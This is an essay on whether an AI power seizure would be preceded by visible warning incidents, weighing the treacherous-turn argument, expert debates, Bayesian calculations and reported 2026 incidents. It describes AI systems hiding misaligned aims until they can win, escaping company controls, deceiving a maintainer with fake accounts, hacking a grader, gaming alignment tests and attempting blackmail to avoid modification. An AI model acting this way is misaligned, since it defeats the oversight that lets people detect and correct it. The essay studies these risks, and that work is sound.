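Scoring precursors is useful only if a catastrophe usually leaves partial failures behind on the way. According to a well-known argument, one kind of catastrophe would not: an AI agent seizing power from people. The argument has three premises:

1. Seizing power succeeds only above some level of ability.
2. A misaligned system below that level, if it understands its position, behaves well until it can win.
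3. AI systems pass the level faster than people can learn from failed attempts.

"Misaligned" here means the system would take power if it could. If the premises are true, people should expect a clean record whether or not a disaster is coming.

### A record that improves until the disaster

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a scenario in which driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians. Engineers respond by building smarter systems, which have fewer accidents, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. A far more capable AI then passes every test in its sandbox. After the researchers release it, it acts against them.

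Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn" and sums it up as "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". An analyst who used capability as a covariate would find the failure rate falling reliably with each generation, and would extend that trend past the point where greater capability starts to increase the danger.

The turn could happen in two ways. In one, the AI hides its aims while it is weak. It might even malfunction on purpose in a reassuring way, adding misleading failures to the incident record so that engineers put more trust in its successor.

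In the other version, the AI has nothing to hide at first. Bostrom imagines an AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy. It does useful work until it becomes clever enough to see that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal better. Before then, even a perfect tool for reading its thoughts would find no harmful plan. This version doesn't need the second premise, because the early good behaviour is sincere.

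Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built on the first and third premises in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster. He argued that people have to succeed on their first try with a dangerously capable system, because a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) add that harm need not grow in proportion to ability. They argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence (AI far beyond humans in every field) would not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to being human did not get a tenth of the way to the moon.

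Bensinger and colleagues (2025) support the third premise in *The Problem* with the example of the board game Go. Within a year, AI went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. They expect AI with general abilities to pass the human level quickly too. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so progress there may be a poor guide to how fast an AI could learn to overpower a government.

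### One threshold or many

The first premise treats the ability to seize power as a single level. An Alignment Forum entry, *Treacherous Turn*, mentions two levels, one at which an agent can take what it wants by force and one at which it can resist attempts to shut it down or change its goals. If an agent reached the second well before the first, it might openly refuse a shutdown while still unable to take what it wants by force, and that refusal would be a precursor.

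The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, reject the idea that an agent outside human control is catastrophic in itself. They want to identify the specific harms it could cause, such as cyberattacks or help with biological weapons, and build defences against each one. On this view, how capable an agent must be to succeed depends on the obstacles it faces, so better controls mean it must be more capable.

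Seizing power would probably take many steps, but this doesn't guarantee that AI agents would approach success gradually. Suppose it takes five steps, and an agent has the same chance of succeeding at each. If that chance is 50%, the whole plan works 3% of the time, rising to 33% if the chance is 80% and 77% if it is 95%. Steady improvement at each step can therefore take agents from almost certain failure to probable success within a few model generations.

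Kapoor and Narayanan also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They say they underestimated how uneven AI progress is, so they were surprised by how quickly AI improved at cybersecurity. These admissions weaken the case that defenders will see each dangerous ability coming, though they don't establish a single threshold.

### Systems that try too early

Most of the debate concerns the second premise. In a 2020 online discussion, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the same reasoning would imply that no human ever deceives another before being able to take over the world. People often commit fraud despite poor odds, and get caught. Shah expected some misaligned AIs to be too clumsy to carry out their plans. Other AIs might expect their developers to replace them soon and, since they would never get a better chance, try something that would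 probably fail.

Evan Hubinger, who later joined Anthropic, replied that advanced models are likely to be very similar because developers copy them and fine-tune new ones from old ones, and misaligned models might help build their own successors. He argued that models with the same goals would either all act or all hold back. A model facing replacement would also have less reason to take a risk, since its successor would probably have the same goals. Shah doubted that misaligned goals would be so uniform, because companies train models for very different tasks.

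Much of this disagreement depends on two probabilities: the chance p that an attempt now would succeed, and the chance w that the system's goals will prevail if it waits. If the system gains nothing from a failed attempt, a system that reasons well will try when p is greater than w.

If the system's replacement will have different goals, w might be only 1%. A plan with a 2% chance of success would then seem worth trying, and since such plans fail 49 times for every success, the record would contain many failed attempts. If its successors will share its goals, w might be 90%. The system would then wait for a plan with a better than 90% chance of success, and fewer than one attempt in ten would fail.

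Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, pointed out that the argument can hold even if AIs' abilities grow gradually. If AIs become good at deception and at judging whether a takeover would work before they become good at taking over, their first attempt will probably succeed. Kokotajlo compared this to a mutiny, where sailors keep quiet until enough of them have agreed to join.

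Shah accepted that the first takeover attempt might well be the successful one, but thought this mattered little, because lesser crimes would come earlier. He gave rough probabilities for several kinds of visible misbehaviour, assuming gradual progress and that nobody had solved the problem by the time AIs capable of such harm were doing a significant amount of work:

- 95% for minor damage, such as a cleaning robot that knowingly sweeps dust under the rug
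- 90% for acts comparable to crimes, such as embezzling a company's money
- 60% for major damage, such as blowing up a building while hiding the plan from its users
- 20% for a failed attempt to take over the world

Hubinger expected that, by default, no deployed model would cause obvious harm through deception before it was too late. The events of 2026 fit Shah's forecast better. Agents broke into real companies' systems, and Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to deceive a software maintainer. These acts were comparable to crimes, though they happened during tests, not ordinary use. They are also evidence against Kokotajlo's ordering of the skills, at least for Mythos 5, which often misjudged whether its targets were real.

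Flawless concealment is also harder when a model handles more tasks. If a misaligned model failed to hide its aims once in a million tasks, it would slip ten times a day in a service that handles ten million a day. Skorburg (2026) argues in *Will AI Harm Us?* that the unreliability of today's agents protects people from a takeover for now, but expects the gap between what agents can do and how reliably they do it to close. A model could also avoid most slips by not reasoning about power until it detected a rare sign that it could win. It would then have no opportunity to slip during ordinary tasks, however many it handled.

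### The time between clumsy and unstoppable

The third premise compares two speeds: how fast AI improves, and how fast people learn from its failures.

In another discussion from 2020, the AI researcher Paul Christiano expected a long middle period in which AI employees would embezzle funds, AI assistants would threaten their users, and AI soldiers would desert, and the systems would then try to cover it up. Kokotajlo had suggested that the range between "too stupid to do significant damage" and "too smart to fail at takeover" was very narrow. Christiano found this plausible if significant damage meant taking over a country, but not if it meant killing many people or frightening those who heard about it.

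Christiano gave a probability of only about 10% to 20% to a scenario in which every AI aims to take over and the only alarming event would be a failed attempt. He thought it much more likely that developers would gradually eliminate other failures until the only ones left came from AIs that behave well while waiting for a chance to turn on them. In that case, precursors would appear for years and then stop.

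Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI developers can learn fast enough, however long the middle period lasts. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaky cooling line, because they understood every part of the spacecraft. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when an AI misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

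The incidents of 2026 give a rough idea of how fast agents improve and how fast people discover and respond to their failures. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) report in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that OpenAI's agents began getting loose inside the company in May, but the public learned how serious the problem was only in August. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every four months, as Trout and colleagues estimated, it grew about 1.7-fold in those three months. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic then slowed some of their training to improve safety.

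The companies therefore learned something before the next big jump in ability. But they learned from agents that left plenty of traces, and a network connection is easier to fix than a model's motives. Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months, because AI that improves itself might suddenly become able to topple states.

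### What a clean record would prove

Bayes' rule shows how much a clean record should reassure people. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a developer's last 20 models were all misaligned or all harmless. Harmless models would certainly leave a clean record. If π is the prior probability that the models were misaligned, and L is the chance that misaligned models would leave a clean record, the probability of misalignment after seeing one is

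πL / (πL + 1 − π)

If misaligned models conceal their misalignment perfectly, L is 1 and the probability stays at 50%, however many models there are. If each of the 20 models had an independent 10% chance of making a visible attempt, L is 0.9²⁰, or 0.12, and the probability falls to about 11%. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

| Assumption about misaligned models | Chance of a clean record | Probability of misalignment afterwards |
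|---|---|---|
| Perfect concealment | 1 | 50% |
| 10% chance each, independent, all attempts noticed | 0.12 | 11% |
| The same, but people notice half the attempts | 0.36 | 26% |
| The same, but people notice a tenth of them | 0.82 | 45% |
| Five families of four models that always act alike, all noticed | 0.59 | 37% |
| All 20 models always act alike, all noticed | 0.90 | 47% |

The reassuring figure of 11% therefore depends on independence and detection, and there are reasons to doubt both. Successive models from one company share data, methods and sometimes weights. The OpenAI agents that escaped in 2026 were not independent either. Kapoor and Narayanan describe some of them communicating through an old wiki despite restrictions on communication.

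Detection was also poor. Anthropic found its January break-in only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a filter related to chemical and biological weapons. If nobody was looking during those months, they can't be counted as free of incidents.

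Suppose an observer is unsure about concealment and gives equal weight to two kinds of misaligned model, one that conceals its misalignment perfectly and one with the 10% chance of a visible attempt. After 20 clean models, the probability of misalignment is 36%. Further clean models can't bring it below 33%, because a model that conceals its misalignment perfectly would also look clean. To lower the probability further, people need another kind of evidence, such as what a model's internal workings reveal about its aims.

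The calculation also covers only the 20 past models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger judged most current models to be pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. These views are consistent for someone who expects alignment to get harder as models become more capable.

### The record is not clean

There are now many real cases of AI agents breaking rules, evading controls and deceiving people. Kapoor and Narayanan think these cases support their "continuity hypothesis", because the behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. Yudkowsky and colleagues see the same cases as a sign that their 2025 warnings were right, because agents worked together to cheat on tasks and to gain resources and internet access.

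Both readings have some support. The incidents refute the claim that nothing alarming would happen before a catastrophe. They also rule out one reassuring explanation for a clean record, that AI agents would never do such things.

The incidents have different implications for models that were involved and models that were not. Suppose 60% of models are safe, 30% are reckless and 10% are patient, meaning that they hide their aims. Suppose also that a reckless model has a 50% chance of causing a visible incident, and the others 1%. After an incident, the chance that the model involved is patient falls from 10% to 0.6%, since a patient model would avoid drawing attention to itself over a test exercise. For a model with no incidents, the chance rises slightly, to 12%. Catching reckless models therefore does little to rule out patient ones among the rest.

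Retraining could make this worse. Suppose that 30 of 100 such models are reckless and 10 are patient. Developers retrain the reckless ones, and 27 of them stop misbehaving visibly. If 18 of those have become safe and the other nine have only learned to avoid visible misbehavior, visible failures fall by 90% while the number of patient models rises from 10 to 19.

Nobody knows how realistic those proportions are, but experts already disagree over a case of this kind. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared after the July 2026 incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models did better because training had improved or because the models knew they were being tested. Cotra raises the same doubt about companies' alignment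 tests in general, since training may only have taught the models to game them.

### Recklessness and the pursuit of power

If reckless agents are an early form of power-seeking agents, their failure rate is evidence about the risk of a takeover. But if recklessness is a separate failure mode, developers could eliminate it without changing that risk.

Companies have an interest in the answer. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its incidents were best understood as a result of misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from this claim, according to a critic whose complaints appear in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Many cybersecurity specialists also blame careless companies, while much of the AI safety community sees an alignment crisis. Kapoor and Narayanan side mainly with the security specialists, but say old security methods won't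 be enough for more capable agents.

If the danger is an AI like the one that implants electrodes in its sponsor, then recklessness is a precursor. Hundreds of OpenAI agents took a similar shortcut on a small scale when they hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how a test was grading them. Such shortcuts should become more dangerous as agents become more capable.

If the danger is an AI that hides its aims, a more relevant precursor would be an agent that passed up an easy success on its task to avoid notice. Reckless agents don't do that, and incident databases would not record it, because nothing would appear to go wrong. The 2026 incidents are therefore poor evidence about how many models have hidden aims.

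### METR's reason for calling the risk low

In an August 2026 risk report covering its models up to mid-July, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe.

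The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one, and examples missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but requested only minor changes, and the conclusions stayed the same.

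The reason for a low rating matters because some reasons expire sooner than others. For a rough calculation, the risk is a product of three probabilities:

risk = chance of severe hidden misalignment × chance that the model is able to cause a catastrophe × chance that safeguards fail

Suppose these are 5%, 1% and 50%. The risk is then one in 4,000. If the next model has a 20% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, and nothing else changes, the risk rises to one in 200. Now suppose the developer had strong evidence that the chance of misalignment was only 0.05%, and assumed that the model was certainly able to cause a catastrophe. The risk would again be one in 4,000, but greater ability could not raise it. Retraining could still make the next model more misaligned, so the developer would need to check that misalignment was still this unlikely.

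Limited ability is the first premise of the no-precursor argument, applied to models below the threshold. A harmless model and one waiting for an opportunity would both behave well there, so the July models' good behaviour doesn't show which kind they were. Anthropic also relies on limited ability. Its argument's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, though it lists as a limitation that these might be stronger than it believes. If a model did have hidden misalignment in all situations, Anthropic thinks it would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm.

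METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered the much weaker Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, already relied on those models' limited abilities and on experience with earlier models. Each new generation requires new evidence that the limits still hold.

The evidence may also become harder to get. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated AI research, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold. According to the blog post on the August report, Anthropic's best task-based tests of the ability to automate AI research no longer distinguish between models, because the models do too well on them. If AI speeds up AI research, a more dangerous model will arrive sooner after METR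 reviews the previous one, which makes the third premise more plausible.

### Precursors that nobody heeds

Yudkowsky and Soares also make a different argument, easily confused with the first. They think a superintelligence would give no warning, but that weaker AIs have already given many. Their examples include models that cheated on coding problems, pretended to share their developers' aims, or tried blackmail in laboratory tests to avoid modification. They recall that around 2010 some people expected the world to take the danger seriously if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape, but they think the world reacted with indifference when this happened.

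Better incident records can help predict a takeover only if it would have precursors. If there are precursors and people ignore them, the records still contain useful information, and the problem is how people respond to it.

Yudkowsky and Soares think each warning sign makes the next one less newsworthy, so a slightly more competent escape attempt by an AI would seem like old news. They also expect people to draw the wrong lesson from a real disaster. If a terrorist used AI to create a pandemic, AI companies might say the solution was to build better AI for defence, or a smarter model that could recognise such users. Their main historical example is COVID-19. They argue that even a small chance that a laboratory had caused the pandemic should have been enough to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, but as of August 2025 such research was continuing largely as before.

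Kapoor and Narayanan describe the reaction in 2026 as fierce, given how little harm the incidents did, and credit the AI safety community with keeping up the pressure. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a forum post, describes finding Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book underwhelming but being moved by the agents' behaviour. By the definition used here, these incidents were warning shots, at least for some people. Kokotajlo originally set a much stricter standard in 2020, requiring a single event that would change the minds of half the sceptics. After Christiano objected, he agreed that a series of smaller events could work just as well and was more likely.

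People who take a warning seriously can still disagree about which danger it points to. Kapoor and Narayanan want companies to invest in controlling agents, use the methods that already exist, and be liable for what their agents do. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the development of more capable AI. Kapoor and Narayanan's measures would make incidents like those of 2026 rarer whichever side is right. But if the main danger is agents with hidden aims, the fall in incidents could mislead people into thinking the danger had passed.
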